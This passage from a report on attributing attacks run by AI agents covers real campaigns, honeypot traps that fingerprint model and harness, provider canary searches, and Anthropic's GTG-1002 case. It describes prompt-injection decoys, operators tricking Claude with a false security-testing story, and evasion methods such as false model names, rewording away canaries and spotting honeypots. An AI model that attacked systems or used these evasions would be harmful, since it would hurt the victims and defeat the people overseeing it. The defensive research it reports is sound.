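TrendAI could tell these apart partly from the documentation. CyberStrikeAI had produced an index of evidence and a report in the same format for every organization, which people taking notes as they worked would be unlikely to do. But the tool creates that uniformity, so the documents would look much the same whoever ran it. The first server's agents could also produce forms and fake login pages in Japanese, which shows only what language the victims read.

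TrendAI found no evidence that the three servers shared an operator, and it did not know which models the attackers used. Investigators can therefore have an attacker's tools and logs without being able to identify the model. The second campaign also sought cheap access to AI computing by attacking other people's AI services. An attacker who gains such access may leave behind a provider key or server address that leads investigators to another victim.

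ARTEX shows why identifying a system's developer may not identify its users. YAC News reports that the developer published it on 26 July 2026, and the FBI says malicious use began no later than August. The Wall Street Journal identified the developer as a Chinese engineer, who has denied any connection to the attacks and said ARTEX was meant for research and authorized testing. Even without that denial, the attackers could be someone else, because anyone could have used the code once it was public. ARTEX also doesn't include a model, so investigators have to identify the model used in an attack separately.

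Modified copies can provide better clues than the original. The security company ReversingLabs sorted 184 samples of ARTEX into 11 families, some with new names such as AntiFox and ScopeWeaver. Using the original does little to link two attackers, but if both use a rare private copy, they may know each other or have the same supplier. An investigator who does not recognize a renamed copy might report it as a new tool and credit it to the wrong builder.

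People downloaded the backdoored copy of ARTEX about 9,000 times, and 62 internet-facing installations were running it in early November. Whoever controlled the backdoor could have launched attacks from those machines, leaving logs that pointed to the people who had installed the tool. No public report shows that anyone did this.

Other public harnesses are spreading. Attackers used one called Cairn against semiconductor, defence and civil society targets, according to Unit 42's *Attackers Use Autonomous AI to Target Semiconductor, Defense and Civil Society Sectors* (2026). Hermes Agent, the harness from the Zhuhai case, appeared again in July 2026 in an operation against Thailand's finance ministry. Hunt.io and Diachenko (2026), in *Thailand's Ministry of Finance Targeted With Hermes AI Agent Running Unattended*, found the operation through three open directories on a staging server while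 the agent was still exploring the ministry's network. Because Hermes Agent is public, its use is not a good reason to connect that operation to the person in Zhuhai.

A shared language and shared models are also weak evidence that two campaigns have the same operator. *Chinese-Speaking Operator Uses AI Agents to Target Government and Education Systems* (2026) describes an operator who used commercial models in much the same way as another Chinese speaker whom Hunt.io had reported on in July. Hunt.io treats the two campaigns as separate because their infrastructure, other tools and targets differed.

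### What agents write on their victims' machines

Some agent-written text reaches the victim, so investigators can read it without finding the attacker's server. *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks* (Dekel and Fakterman, 2026), a November survey, examined campaigns in which attackers used autonomous agents. *Hackers' AI Agents Ran Real Break-Ins at Machine Speed* (Faisal, 2026) reports that there were more than ten of these campaigns between July and September 2026. Each began with a web shell on a vulnerable web application, and the attacker then handed the work to an agent.

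The agents organized their commands under section headings and wrote unusually detailed comments. In more than half of the campaigns, their scripts also contained notes explaining what the agents were doing and why. Such notes give investigators a small part of what a session log would contain. They can show why an agent took a step, but they usually don't show who gave the order or how it was worded.

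The timing of commands helped show when a person was in control. The median gap between commands was 23.9 seconds when a human was working and 1.4 seconds after the agent took over. In one attack, the agent ran about 800 different commands in 140 minutes of activity spread over two days. People still set the goals and made the main decisions, such as telling the agent to target the payment system. The agents then collected passwords, moved between machines and tried other methods when one failed.

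It can be hard to tell whether a goal came from the operator or the agent. At an American hospitality and gaming company, an agent found the names of cloud storage areas and went straight for payment and financial data. The operator may have asked for that data, or the agent may have chosen it because it looked valuable. The operator's prompt would probably show which, but the victim does not have it.

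The survey provides good evidence that agents did much of the work, but little evidence of whose agents they were. Faisal notes that the agents wrote new code, which left no stable signature to connect an attack to a particular group. Investigators may still be able to identify the model and harness from their behavior.

### Would the clues survive a careful operator?

| Case | Where the evidence came from | Conclusion about the attacker | What the agents did |
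|---|---|---|---|
| Zhuhai | A file server the agent exposed | A Chinese speaker in Zhuhai, with moderate confidence in the location | Chose and attacked targets alone, without success |
| BOSSAI | The operator's whole working environment | One person in Taiwan, motive unclear | Much of the scanning and attacking, with many mistakes |
| exploit_agent | A staging server, reportedly left open by mistake | Russian speakers, no group or state named | Everything from studying a fix to running the attack |
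| CyberStrikeAI | An exposed server | No known link to the operators of the other two servers | Most steps, from finding weaknesses to writing reports |
| November survey | Commands and scripts on victims' machines | Agents at work, but no signature that points to a group | Most steps after the first break-in |

Carelessness exposed the files in at least three of the five cases. In the Zhuhai case, the agent made the mistake, but the operator had let it work in a folder that contained everything. BOSSAI is harder to classify, but because all 12 agents were kept in one environment, a single exposure could reveal the whole operation. Only the November survey did not need an exposed server, and it reveals the least about who was responsible.

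These cases overrepresent careless attackers, because security companies search the internet for open directories and so mostly find people who leave them open. An operator who keeps an agent in an isolated folder, requires a password for every server and deletes logs each day is unlikely to appear in a public report. The proportion of attacks that investigators could solve this way is therefore unknown, and probably much lower than these cases suggest.

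A careful operator could easily remove many of the clues. Hermes Agent would have exposed little in Zhuhai if it had been able to read only a temporary folder. A simple program could strip comments and headings from scripts before the agent uses them, and exploit_agent's developers could have deleted the Russian text. Operators can also avoid names that appear on public projects.

Other evidence is harder to avoid. Police can seize a well-protected server, as they did with LockBit, and may find the same files there. Providers keep their own logs, which the operator cannot delete. The choice of victims also remains visible, although BOSSAI shows that agents can distort it. According to a threat report covered by IT Brief UK, investigators can still see states' broad objectives when different groups share tools and infrastructure. Agents also make new mistakes possible, because an operator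 who lets one work unsupervised cannot check every command. Unit 42 points out that the Zhuhai operation would not have left the same evidence if the operator had done everything by hand.

An attacker could also leave files open on purpose. A model can quickly write thousands of lines of consistent logs, with prompts in the language of whichever country the attacker wants to blame. Tenable considered a false flag when it assessed the files from the Taiwan attack. It judged that the most likely source was a contractor close to the Chinese state or a patriotic hacker, and that direct state sponsorship was almost as likely. Only Dream had published a technical and linguistic analysis of the files, and no second company had confirmed a link to a particular Chinese state body. Dream did not name an attacker, according to OODA Loop's *China Linked Hacker Shows AI Capabilities in APAC Attack*.

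Investigators can test for a forgery by comparing the files with records the attacker does not control. If a session log shows the agent sending a certain command at 14:03, the target's firewall should have a record of a connection at that time, and the model's provider should have a record of a matching call. A match proves only that the attack took place as described. The attacker could still have put a false name in the prompts or written them in a language other than their own. To check for this, investigators need evidence about the person, such as payments or accounts that existed long before the attack.

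## Identifying the model and harness from their behaviour at the target

Security companies obtained many attackers' agent files only because the attackers had left servers open. A defender without such files has only telemetry, meaning the requests and commands that reached the target. Defenders can still use telemetry to identify the adversary configuration (the pairing of model and harness), especially when they build decoys that lead an agent to reveal what it is.

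### From asking questions to setting traps

The easiest way to identify a model is to question it. *LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) sends an application eight chosen queries and passes the answers to a trained classifier, which told 42 model versions apart with more than 95% accuracy. This is active fingerprinting, in which the investigator chooses the model's input and reads its output. The victim of an attack can do neither, and has to use passive fingerprinting, which relies on whatever the model produces while it pursues its own task.

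Honeypots, decoy systems that attract attackers and record what they do, give the defender some influence back. In *LLM Agent Honeypot*, Reworr and Volkov (2024) adapted a decoy remote-login server by adding messages to language models in its welcome banner, files and command output. One message asked the reader to enter the meaningless command "cat8193" before doing anything else. An ordinary attack program would ignore this. A person might obey but would need several seconds to read and type, whereas the researchers' test agents usually answered within 1.7 seconds.

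Over about three months in 2024, the decoy recorded eight possible agents among 8,130,731 attack attempts, about one in a million. At least one of the eight was probably a person, because more than ten seconds often passed between commands. The method could detect an agent but not identify which model it used.

Messages of this kind, known as prompt injections, have since become less useful because newer models recognize them. Pasquini and colleagues planted one in a service, asking attacking agents to report their model and harness. In 30 runs with five models, no agent gave its real name. In the 21 runs where the comparison was fair, every agent called the message a prompt injection, and 12 then called the machine a honeypot or trap. When the same service asked for the model's name in an ordinary-looking connection form, agents gave the right name in 14 of 15 runs, and none treated the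 question as hostile during the attack.

### Making identification a condition of entry

That connection form is one of the "shibboleth traps" that Pasquini and colleagues designed. The name comes from a biblical story in which the way people pronounced a word revealed who they were. Each trap is a working service that holds something an attacker would want, such as the keys to an electricity substation's software. To get it, the agent must complete steps that look like normal security rules or office procedure.

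They built four:

| Decoy | What the agent has to do | What this can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Tool server | Name its model, then write log entries and notes | Model |
| Change desk | Name its model and harness, then file a plan for a change | Model and harness |
| Remote login server | Run a command that states its model and harness | Model and harness |
| Fleet controller | Use leaked credentials and wait for slow replies | Harness |

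The tool server uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to tools, and the change desk uses A2A, a standard for messages between agents.

Pasquini and colleagues call each step a gate and measure how much it can reveal by its discriminative power:

δ(g) = average of TV(g(c), g(c′)) over all pairs of different configurations c and c′

g(c) is the probability distribution of what configuration c enters at gate g. TV, the total variation distance, is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities in two distributions. It is 0 if both configurations enter the same things equally often and 1 if their entries never overlap.

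Suppose a gate requires a username. Configuration A enters "admin" 70% of the time and "root" 30%, B enters each half the time, and C always enters "root". The distance between A and B is ½ × (0.2 + 0.2) = 0.2. Between A and C it is 0.7, and between B and C 0.5, so the average distance, δ, is about 0.47. If a defender knows that the attacker is equally likely to be A or B, the best possible guess from one username is right (1 + 0.2) ÷ 2 = 60% of the time.

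A gate that asks for a paragraph of prose has a much higher δ, because two models rarely write the same paragraph. But δ measures how well someone who knew the exact distributions could tell the models apart. A defender has only a few sample paragraphs from each model, so they will do worse.

Nobody can calculate δ for real agents, so Pasquini and colleagues estimated it by experiment. They had Claude Opus 5 design a trap, ran simulated attacks on it with five models, and asked another AI agent to sort the recordings by attacker without knowing which model had produced each one. They also asked the attacking agents afterwards whether they had suspected a honeypot. A further agent used both results to revise the trap, and the cycle repeated.

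### The names that agents give

In the main test, Pasquini and colleagues gave 15 models seven kinds of task, such as getting initial access or stealing data. They ran the attacks with three public harnesses and used a fourth, Claude Code, only for Claude Opus 5. The agents named a model in 95% of runs on the three traps that requested a model name, but they often named several. In 32% of runs they gave at least one false name.

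When the agents gave a false name, they usually gave a placeholder or the name of a discontinued model, and rarely the name of another model in the test. Thirteen of the 15 models claimed at some point to be a 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, probably because that name is common in training data.

Because of this pattern, the defender can use a simple rule and take the first name that has the right format, refers to a real language model and is not on a list of common false answers. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 gave the tool server six names of retired models, then its own, then another retired one. A defender who relied on the first name alone would have identified the model as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while the rule gives the right answer.

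Across all these runs, the first name was right 76% of the time and the rule 89%. The rule succeeded in all but one of the runs in which an agent gave its true name at any point, so a better way of choosing among the names would add almost nothing. The rule depends on an up-to-date list, because the names of current models will later become common false answers.

### The way models write

If an agent gives no acceptable name, the defender can still use its prose. The classifier that Pasquini and colleagues chose is simple:

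1. Collect the free text that the agent wrote during the attack.
2. Break each word into overlapping sequences of two to five characters. "Rollback" gives "ro", "rol", "roll" and so on.
3. Count the sequences, giving less weight to those that appear in nearly every text.
4. Average the results over all the agent's texts to get one fingerprint for the attack.
5. Subtract the average of the stored fingerprints, so that only the differences between models matter, and pick the model whose template is most similar.

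A template is the average fingerprint of a model's earlier attacks on the same trap. To add a new model, the defender only has to run a few attacks with it and store their average fingerprint. More complicated classifiers did no better than templates on familiar models and did worse on new ones.

| Evidence | Tool server | Change desk |
|---|---|---|
| Declared names only | 88% | 90% |
| Writing only | 45% | 54% |
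| Declared name if acceptable, otherwise writing | 91% | 92% |

The table shows how often the classifier's first choice was correct. A random guess would be right about 7% of the time, so 45% is well above chance. The right model was among the classifier's top three in 67% and 78% of runs. But the headline figure of about 90% comes mostly from agents that told the truth about themselves, and writing added two or three percentage points.

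The combined method stayed 90% to 92% accurate when Pasquini and colleagues tested it on a kind of task or a harness that they had left out of training. Accuracy from writing alone fell by up to nine points on a new kind of task and up to four on a new harness. Accuracy also varied between models. Across the three traps that asked for names, the combined method identified Grok 4.6 in every run but Hy3 in only 79%.

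The test included few of the strongest proprietary models because most of them refuse to carry out attacks. Pasquini and colleagues could use Claude Opus 5 only through a special access program. Attackers face the same refusals, which makes this gap less important, but those who get around them may be using models that the traps were never tested on.

### One recorded attack

A recording of the model Kimi K3 running in the harness OpenClaw shows how quickly the evidence builds up. The agent was attacking an early version of the tool server, which was set up to look as if it held keys for several electricity substations.

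| Seconds | What the agent sent | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | A connection request naming its model as Kimi K3 | Accepted |
| 26 | A log entry for a planned change at the first substation | Accepted |
| 29 | A one-line description of the change | Refused as too short |
| 34 | A longer description | Accepted |
| 39 | An account of the checks made beforehand | Refused |
| 48 | A different account of the checks | Accepted |
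| 54 | A notice to the control room | Accepted |
| 62 | A plan for undoing the change | Accepted, and keys released |

The refusal at 39 seconds was automatic. The trap always refused the third piece of writing once, whatever it said, to make the agent write another. Four seconds after getting the keys, the agent asked for the keys to a second substation, then reused its earlier texts with the site name changed.

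In about a minute, the defender had a model name that passes the rule and seven pieces of prose to check it against. The harness was harder to identify. The connection form also had a field for the client program's name, but the agent entered "netherby-recon", which it had made up from the target's name. In another recorded attack, Kimi K3 ran in the harness OpenCode and claimed to be Gemini 1.5 Pro. That name is on the list of false answers, so only the prose could help identify the model.

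### What gives away a harness

The harness has little effect on how a model writes, so Pasquini and colleagues looked for fixed settings in the harness instead. For example, some harnesses hide anything that looks like a password or key by shortening it before the model sees it. If the model then tries to log in with the shortened version, the decoy records a login attempt that only certain harnesses could have caused.

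The fleet controller leaks three credentials, each in a form that a different set of harnesses masks:

| Credential | Hermes Agent | OpenClaw | OpenCode | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Password inside a web address | Whole | Masked | Whole | Whole |
| Two-part token | Masked | Whole | Whole | Whole |
| Three-part token | Masked | Masked | Whole | Whole |

Any of the three lets the agent continue, and every harness leaves at least one readable. If these four harnesses are the only candidates, an agent that sends back a shortened two-part token must be running in Hermes Agent, and one that sends back the whole three-part token must be running in OpenCode or Claude Code. The defender needs another observation to tell those two apart.

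The way a harness handles slow commands can help identify it. Suppose a decoy controller takes 150 seconds to answer a request that the agent expects to be instant. Some harnesses stop the command after a fixed time, some leave it running while the model carries on, and others wait. The decoy records which side ended the connection and when, along with any other requests that arrived in the meantime. It also records whether several checks arrive together or one after another, since only some harnesses run a model's commands in parallel.

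Each observation is compatible with only some harnesses, and the defender keeps those that fit every observation. This method identified the right harness in 92% of runs. In 44% of runs, the observations ruled out every other harness. In another 47%, the defender had to rely on weaker clues, which the model could have produced without the harness, for instance by setting its own time limit.

The method failed in six runs. In three, the model's behaviour made a weak clue misleading, and the other three sessions had only four to six requests each. Claude Opus 5 was the only model that ran in Claude Code, so some of the success in identifying that harness may reflect the model's behaviour rather than the harness's.

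Pasquini and colleagues read the default settings of about twenty harnesses and wrote the rules before the test, so the rules can identify harnesses that have never attacked the decoy. But defaults change between versions, and an operator could presumably change a time limit or turn masking off.

Harnesses also leave traces at other levels. *Whose Agent Are You?* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) compares three open-source harnesses for web-browsing agents, all running the same model so that any differences come from the harness. It records how each one sets up encryption, requests pages and interacts with them.

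### Agents with orders to conceal their model

An operator who knows about these traps can tell the agent to give a false name. Pasquini and colleagues tried this with six models on the change desk. They told the agents never to reveal which model they were and to answer any question about it with one of three false names.

The agents gave the false name in 92% of runs. Declared names were right only 8% of the time, down from 95% for the same models without the order to give a false name. The combined method also fell to 8%, because it uses the writing only when there is no acceptable name. Accuracy from writing alone fell only slightly, from 81% to 77%.

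Pasquini and colleagues suggest accepting a name only if the defender has a template for that model, and otherwise identifying the model from its writing. This raises accuracy under concealment to 79%. However, it works here because all three false names belonged to models without templates, so an operator who chose the name of one of the 15 tested models would get past it.

If the defender treated a mismatch between the declared name and the writing as a warning, many truthful agents would trigger it, because identifying the model from the writing alone was wrong about half the time in the main experiment.

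The 77% is probably also higher than a defender should expect in practice, because the templates came from attacks with the same models and harnesses, on the same kind of task, as the attacks being identified. An operator could use a second model to rewrite everything the agent sends, which Pasquini and colleagues did not test.

### Commands and clicks

*Trace* (Ediga and Chattopadhyay, 2026) identifies the model behind an agent from the commands the agent types after breaking into a honeypot. Pasquini and colleagues report that this method identified the correct model family in 98% of sessions.

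That is higher than 90%, but the task was easier. The seven models each came from a different family, so the classifier never had to distinguish two versions from one developer. All the sessions came from one scenario with the same task, and the training and test data had the same make-up. *Trace* also does not identify the harness. Its advantage is that real servers can record commands too, so a similar method might work when the attacker never touches a decoy.

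A change of harness can make a model much harder to identify from its behaviour. In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on the clicks, scrolling, keypresses and timing of 14 models searching Wikipedia and shopping on Amazon. When they trained and tested it on the same harness, it identified the easiest model with an F1 score of up to 0.96. F1 combines how many of a model's sessions the classifier finds with how often it is right when it names that model. When they tested the classifier on a different harness, its performance fell almost to chance. Training on both harnesses raised the average F1 score to between 0.74 and 0.81.

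The writing classifier lost only a few points on a new harness, probably because the model chooses an agent's words, while the harness controls much of the timing of its clicks. Lugoloobi and colleagues also found that random delays between actions made their classifier much less accurate, but retraining it on delayed sessions restored most of its accuracy. A simple disguise like this therefore works mainly until defenders have collected examples of it.

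### Linking attacks to one another

An investigator may care more about whether two attacks came from the same source than about which model was used. White, Jafari and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *Black-Box Forensics for Conversational LLM Agents*, studied both questions for conversational agents, such as the chatbots that scammers use. They identified the model behind a conversation with 98% accuracy, though from only six candidates. They then trained a second system to judge whether two conversations came from the same agent, meaning the same model with the same system prompt.

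The system reached an AUC of 0.77 from one pair of conversations and 0.94 from 50 conversations per agent. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen matching pair scores higher than a randomly chosen non-matching pair, so guessing gives 0.5. The test was hard because the agents in the non-matching pairs used the same model and differed only in their prompts, which the system had not seen before. When another model paraphrased every reply, the AUC fell by 0.10, but ten pairs of conversations brought it back to 0.94.

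The system also worked on real conversations with suspected scammers, achieving an AUC of 0.81. It scored 0.96 before White and colleagues removed messages that an account had repeated word for word, so copied text had provided much of the easy evidence.

Even a system with an AUC of 0.94 would produce many false links in a large investigation. At one setting, with 50 conversations per agent, the system found 76% of matching pairs and wrongly flagged 7.3% of the others. If an investigator compared 1,000 pairs, ten of which matched, the system would flag about eight of the ten and about 72 of the other 990, so only about one flagged pair in ten would be a real match. The system is therefore useful for choosing which accounts to examine, but not for accusing anyone.

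A match on the system prompt is more informative about the operator than a match on the model, unless the prompt came with a public harness. The method also requires a conversation with the agent, which is rarely possible when the agent is breaking into a server.

*Cross-Agent Campaign Attribution* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2026) tries to link attacks on a company's AI agents. In its example, an agent that reviews code reads a comment with a planted instruction to steal a login key. Minutes later, a customer-service agent receives a reworded version of the instruction. Each team sees one odd event, but a gateway that handles traffic for all the company's agents could connect the two.

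Park and colleagues' method gives each pair of sessions a similarity score, with 60% of the weight on the order and outcome of the agents' tool calls and 40% on the wording of the prompt. On about 2,000 simulated sessions, it linked attacks from the same campaign with an AUC of 0.82. Including timing did not improve the result. Standard detectors, which are designed to assess one session at a time, reached an AUC of at most 0.52 when adapted for linking.

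Park and colleagues then made the problem harder by having the same attacker write in different styles and different attackers write in the same style. The combined score fell to 0.60. Wording alone scored 0.27, which is worse than guessing, because it now favoured the wrong pairs. Tool use alone scored 0.69, so an attacker's steps were harder to disguise than its wording.

However, the simulation gave each attacker its own tool preferences. Real attackers who let the same model choose their steps might not differ in this way. Park and colleagues also left out attackers who can see the detector's scores and adapt to them. They recommend that human analysts review any suggested links.

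### Unknown models and altered ones

If a model has no template, a classifier that picks the nearest one will name whichever known model's writing is most similar, unless the defender also sets a minimum similarity. Detecting that a model is new is difficult. In Lugoloobi and colleagues' tests, the AUC for separating unknown models from known ones was above 0.60 for most models, reached 0.84 for the best and fell below 0.5 for some.

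If an agent declares its model's name, investigators can identify the model even without a template for it. In a small trial on the internet, Pasquini and colleagues identified an attacker as DeepSeek-V4.1 running in DeepSeek Harness, neither of which was in their experiments. They had no template for that model, so the identification presumably relied on the name the agent gave.

Altered models are also hard to identify, and attackers have good reason to use them. The BOSSAI operator, for example, switched to models that no longer refused requests. *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) tested whether LLMmap could trace 22 suspect models to the models they came from. LLMmap's first choice was right for five, and its top three included the right answer for 11. LLMmap can question a model directly, so a defender with only telemetry would probably find this at least as hard. Investigators who have the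 weights can compare them with those of known models.

An attacker may also spread the work over several models, as Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026) expect in a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. If two models write the texts in one attack, the average fingerprint of those texts may resemble neither model's. Mittelsteadt and colleagues nevertheless recommend agent honeypots, partly because so little is known about how these attackers behave, and ask existing honeypot operators to start collecting data on agents.

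### Agents that recognize a decoy or leave early

All of this depends on the agent using the decoy. *Rouxii* (Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) describes an AI attacker that correctly identified 97% of honeypots when given instructions on how to spot them, and 19% without the instructions. For decoys that imitate industrial equipment, the instructions raised the figure from 11% to 97%. In *LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots* (Xie, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues, 2026), the attacking agent can abandon any machine it suspects is a honeypot.

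The honeypots in the *Rouxii* test were popular open-source ones, whose telltale signs an attacker can learn in advance. Newly designed traps should be harder to spot, at least at first. *Honeyval* found that decoys using a language model to write their responses fooled attacking agents much more often, and kept them busy for longer, than decoys that follow fixed rules. Pasquini and colleagues expect any trap to lose its value with use, so they automated the design of new ones. They have also published the code for their traps, so attackers can study those too.

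An agent may keep attacking after it recognizes a decoy. In the prompt-injection experiment, agents that had identified the decoy kept attacking and warned their operator. The defender would still get evidence, but the operator could avoid the decoy next time.

Short visits make identification harder even if the agent suspects nothing, because most kinds of evidence improve with quantity and a few requests may not be enough to identify a harness. A declared name is the exception, because the agent gives it at the start. In the Kimi K3 recording, a defender would have had the model's name even if the agent had left after ten seconds.

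### From the software to its user

Correctly identifying the model and harness does not identify the person behind the attack. As with attackers' habits, a match with a known group's usual model and harness is strong evidence only if few other attackers use the same combination. Researchers have studied popular harnesses the most, so the combinations that are easiest to recognize may also reveal the least about who is using them.

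Nobody has published figures on how often real attackers use each pairing of model and harness, so investigators cannot yet tell how strong a match is as evidence. A large network of honeypots could provide those figures, and Pasquini and colleagues plan to build one.

Some decoys try to reach the operator directly by running code on the attacker's machine, which raises legal objections because it is a form of hacking back.

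Investigators can more safely use the model's name to find out whom to ask for records. In the Kimi K3 recording, the full model name the agent gave began with "openrouter", a service that passes requests to many models. If that name was accurate, the defender would know of a company that might have logs of the attack and an account linked to it. If the operator ran the model privately, investigators would need other leads, such as canaries, which are planted items that can lead to an account when the attacker uses them.

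## What model providers and developers can trace

An agent that uses a hosted model has to send the model whatever it reads, and the provider logs it, so a canary that the agent reads can lead to an account. But the provider does not know which of its many customers to look at.

### What the provider's records contain

Suppose an agent breaks into a hospital's booking system at 03:12. The hospital's logs show requests from a rented server. For the same minute, the model provider's logs may contain the operator's instructions, the page the hospital's server returned, the model's reasoning about that page and the command it wrote next. These records are linked to an account, which usually includes an email address, a means of payment and the network addresses the customer connected from.

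The provider may also be the only party with the model's full reasoning, which can show why the agent did something nobody asked for.

A provider's logs do not show whether the harness ran the commands the model wrote. The provider may also fail to recognize an attack, because an operator can divide it into small tasks that look like ordinary security work.

Investigators who find the operator's key in a captured harness can use it to identify the account directly. Malware that calls a hosted model can also lead them to an account. Mittelsteadt and colleagues report that in 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency team found LAMEHUG, a Russian program that used a language model to generate its commands during the attack. The model's host should have had a record of each request.

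Without a key, investigators can still combine platform records, payment trails and court orders to trace an attack to an account. Chocron and colleagues accept that this works for individual incidents, but they designed their canary protocol as a shortcut because each incident needs its own investigation across several organizations.

### From a planted marker to an account

In the protocol, the victim does not approach the provider directly. It reports the attack to an authority, such as a police force or a platform's abuse team, whose requests the provider can authenticate. Suppose an agent is working its way through a company's servers. The protocol then has four steps:

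1. The authority plants a marker where it expects the agent to go next, such as a file with a random code in its name.
2. A trigger on the file records the time, τ, when the agent reads it. The authority sends the marker to each participating provider and asks for a search of the period from τ − δ to τ + δ, where δ allows for queues and inaccurate clocks.
3. Each provider searches the text that its customers' sessions sent to the model in that period.
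4. The provider that finds a match now has a session and an account. It can warn the customer, suspend the account, or give the details to the authority through the appropriate legal process.

The short period makes the search feasible because the amount of work depends on how many sessions were active then, not on the size of the whole log.

Planting the marker is easy if the agent accepts messages, as a scammer's chatbot does, because the authority can reply to it. An agent that breaks into servers chooses its own route, so the authority has to predict where it will go, for instance by noticing that it is trying network addresses in order. If the prediction is wrong, the agent never reads the marker and the authority learns nothing, but the mistake doesn't implicate anyone else.

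A victim may already have a usable marker. Chocron and colleagues count any long piece of text that the agent read as a marker, provided that no other session contained it during the search period. Many web servers put a random number in every page they send. A company that kept those numbers could ask the provider to search for them after an attack, as long as the agent's harness passed them to the model and the provider still had its logs.

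### Codes and combinations

Chocron and colleagues tested markers on conversational agents, web-scraping agents and agents that attack websites. For the attacks, they gave a small model 15 practice targets, each with hidden text to find. When nothing tampered with the agents' input, a search found every marker the researchers had planted in the conversations and practice targets.

Codes work less well when software cleans up a page before the model reads it. In the attack test, one filter removed anything that looked like a tracking number. Codes in file names still reached the model 90% of the time, compared with 24% for codes in a page's hidden descriptive tags. The filter also removed things the agent needed, and the agent's success rate fell from 46% to 27%. A filter that looked specifically for canaries reduced the agent's success rate to 9%.

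A hostile operator can more easily defend itself by having another model reword everything the agent reads, which removes the code but preserves the meaning. Against such operators, Chocron and colleagues use "semantic" canaries, which are properties of the content itself, such as a caller's mood or a web page's purpose and layout.

A single property such as anger is not enough, because many callers are angry. The authority therefore draws several properties at random from a long list and keeps the selection secret. The provider uses a trained classifier to look for these properties and reports any session that contains at least a set number of them. The table shows the results with five planted properties.

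| Setting | Properties needed for a match | Marked sessions found | Found after general rewording | Found after targeted rewriting | Unmarked sessions wrongly matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 3 of 5 | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Web pages | 4 of 5 | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Attacks on websites | 4 of 5 | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

In targeted rewriting, the operator knows the full list of possible properties and changes every one it finds, without knowing which five the authority planted. This defeated the method in most conversations but had little effect on web pages, where headings, menus and text all repeat the page's purpose.

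The secrecy of the selection matters because the operator has to remove much more than the authority planted. Suppose the list has 30 properties and the provider needs three of the five for a match. The operator escapes by removing at least three of the five. If the operator removes the same s properties from everything the agent reads, and both the removal and the provider's classifier work perfectly, the chance of escaping is

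P = [C(s,3) × C(30 − s,2) + C(s,4) × (30 − s) + C(s,5)] ÷ C(30,5)

where C(a,b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Removing ten properties gives a 19% chance, 15 gives 50% and 20 gives 81%. To be certain, the operator must remove 28.

Removing that much should make the agent worse at its job, and tests with more planted properties support this. In conversations with nine properties, targeted rewriting roughly doubled the length of the messages and lost more than a quarter of the names and numbers, yet the provider still found 84.7% of the sessions. In the attack test, targeted rewriting cut the agent's success rate from 39% to 17% with six properties and from 31% to 9% with seven. These settings differ from those in the table, so the results don't show what the operator would lose by escaping detection in 80% of the conversations there.

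An operator could also have the agent ignore anything with too many properties from the list. At settings that kept the provider's false matches low, the agent would have had to ignore 84% of ordinary conversations, 46% of ordinary web pages and 43% of unmarked attack sessions.

### False matches and privacy

A low error rate can still produce a long list of suspects. If 10,000 sessions were active during the search period, an error rate of 1.5% would flag about 150 innocent sessions along with the real one. The 10.6% rate for web pages would flag about 1,060. Requiring all five properties on web pages cuts the error rate to 2%, but the provider then finds only 86.3% of marked pages. A random code produces almost no false matches, so an authority would do well to plant one too, in case the operator isn't filtering.

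Planting a second set of properties later would also shorten the list. At the 1.5% rate, only about two of the 10,000 innocent sessions would match both times if errors in the two searches were independent.

The figures come from small models and invented conversations, not from a real provider's logs. The error rate for attacks is based on only 150 unmarked sessions. Marked web pages and attack sessions were also longer than unmarked ones, which gave the classifier more text and may have inflated its success.

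Several safeguards protect other customers. The provider carries out the search itself, so the authority never sees unrelated sessions. Nobody has to register an agent in advance. The provider accepts only authorized requests with a legitimate basis, limits their number and records them for audit. Chocron and colleagues also want somebody to review a match before anyone acts on it.

These rules restrict who may ask, but the method can identify anyone whose agent reads a chosen text. A government could plant a marker on a banned news site and ask which customers' agents had visited. The request contains only the markers, the time period and the number needed for a match, so the provider could not tell from it where the marker had been planted. To prevent this, a provider would also have to demand proof of the incident.

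### Agent identifiers and customer checks

Agents could instead identify themselves from the start. Mittelsteadt and colleagues propose agent identifiers for critical infrastructure. These are lasting credentials, attached to an agent's traffic, that the receiving organization can verify cryptographically. A power company, for example, could record which agent had visited. Governments could help organizations match these records and could require infrastructure operators to adopt the system.

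An attacker has no reason to attach a genuine identifier to an agent. Identifiers would be more useful for tracing honest operators whose agents go wrong, and they would let a power company treat any agent without one as suspicious. That check would still miss a human attacker who logs in with a stolen password, and it might miss an agent that does the same, because the agent could look like a human user.

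What investigators learn from an account depends on how carefully the provider checked the customer. An email address and a prepaid card reveal little. Since 2025, OpenAI has asked organizations to verify a government-issued identity document before they can use some of its models. In 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers, which would also cover people who rent computers to run their own models. Criminals can get around such checks with forged documents or a front company, but this costs money and creates more records.

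### GTG-1002: an attribution from the provider's side

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed that a group it calls GTG-1002 was using Claude Code to spy on about 30 organizations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) lists technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies among the first targets. The company spent ten days mapping the operation, banned accounts as it found them and confirmed a handful of break-ins.

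Much of what Anthropic learned was visible only to it, as Claude's provider. The operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate security companies and were testing defences. They divided the attack into tasks that looked harmless on their own and approved important steps, such as using stolen passwords or choosing which data to take. A victim would have seen the intrusion but not the false story or the approvals.

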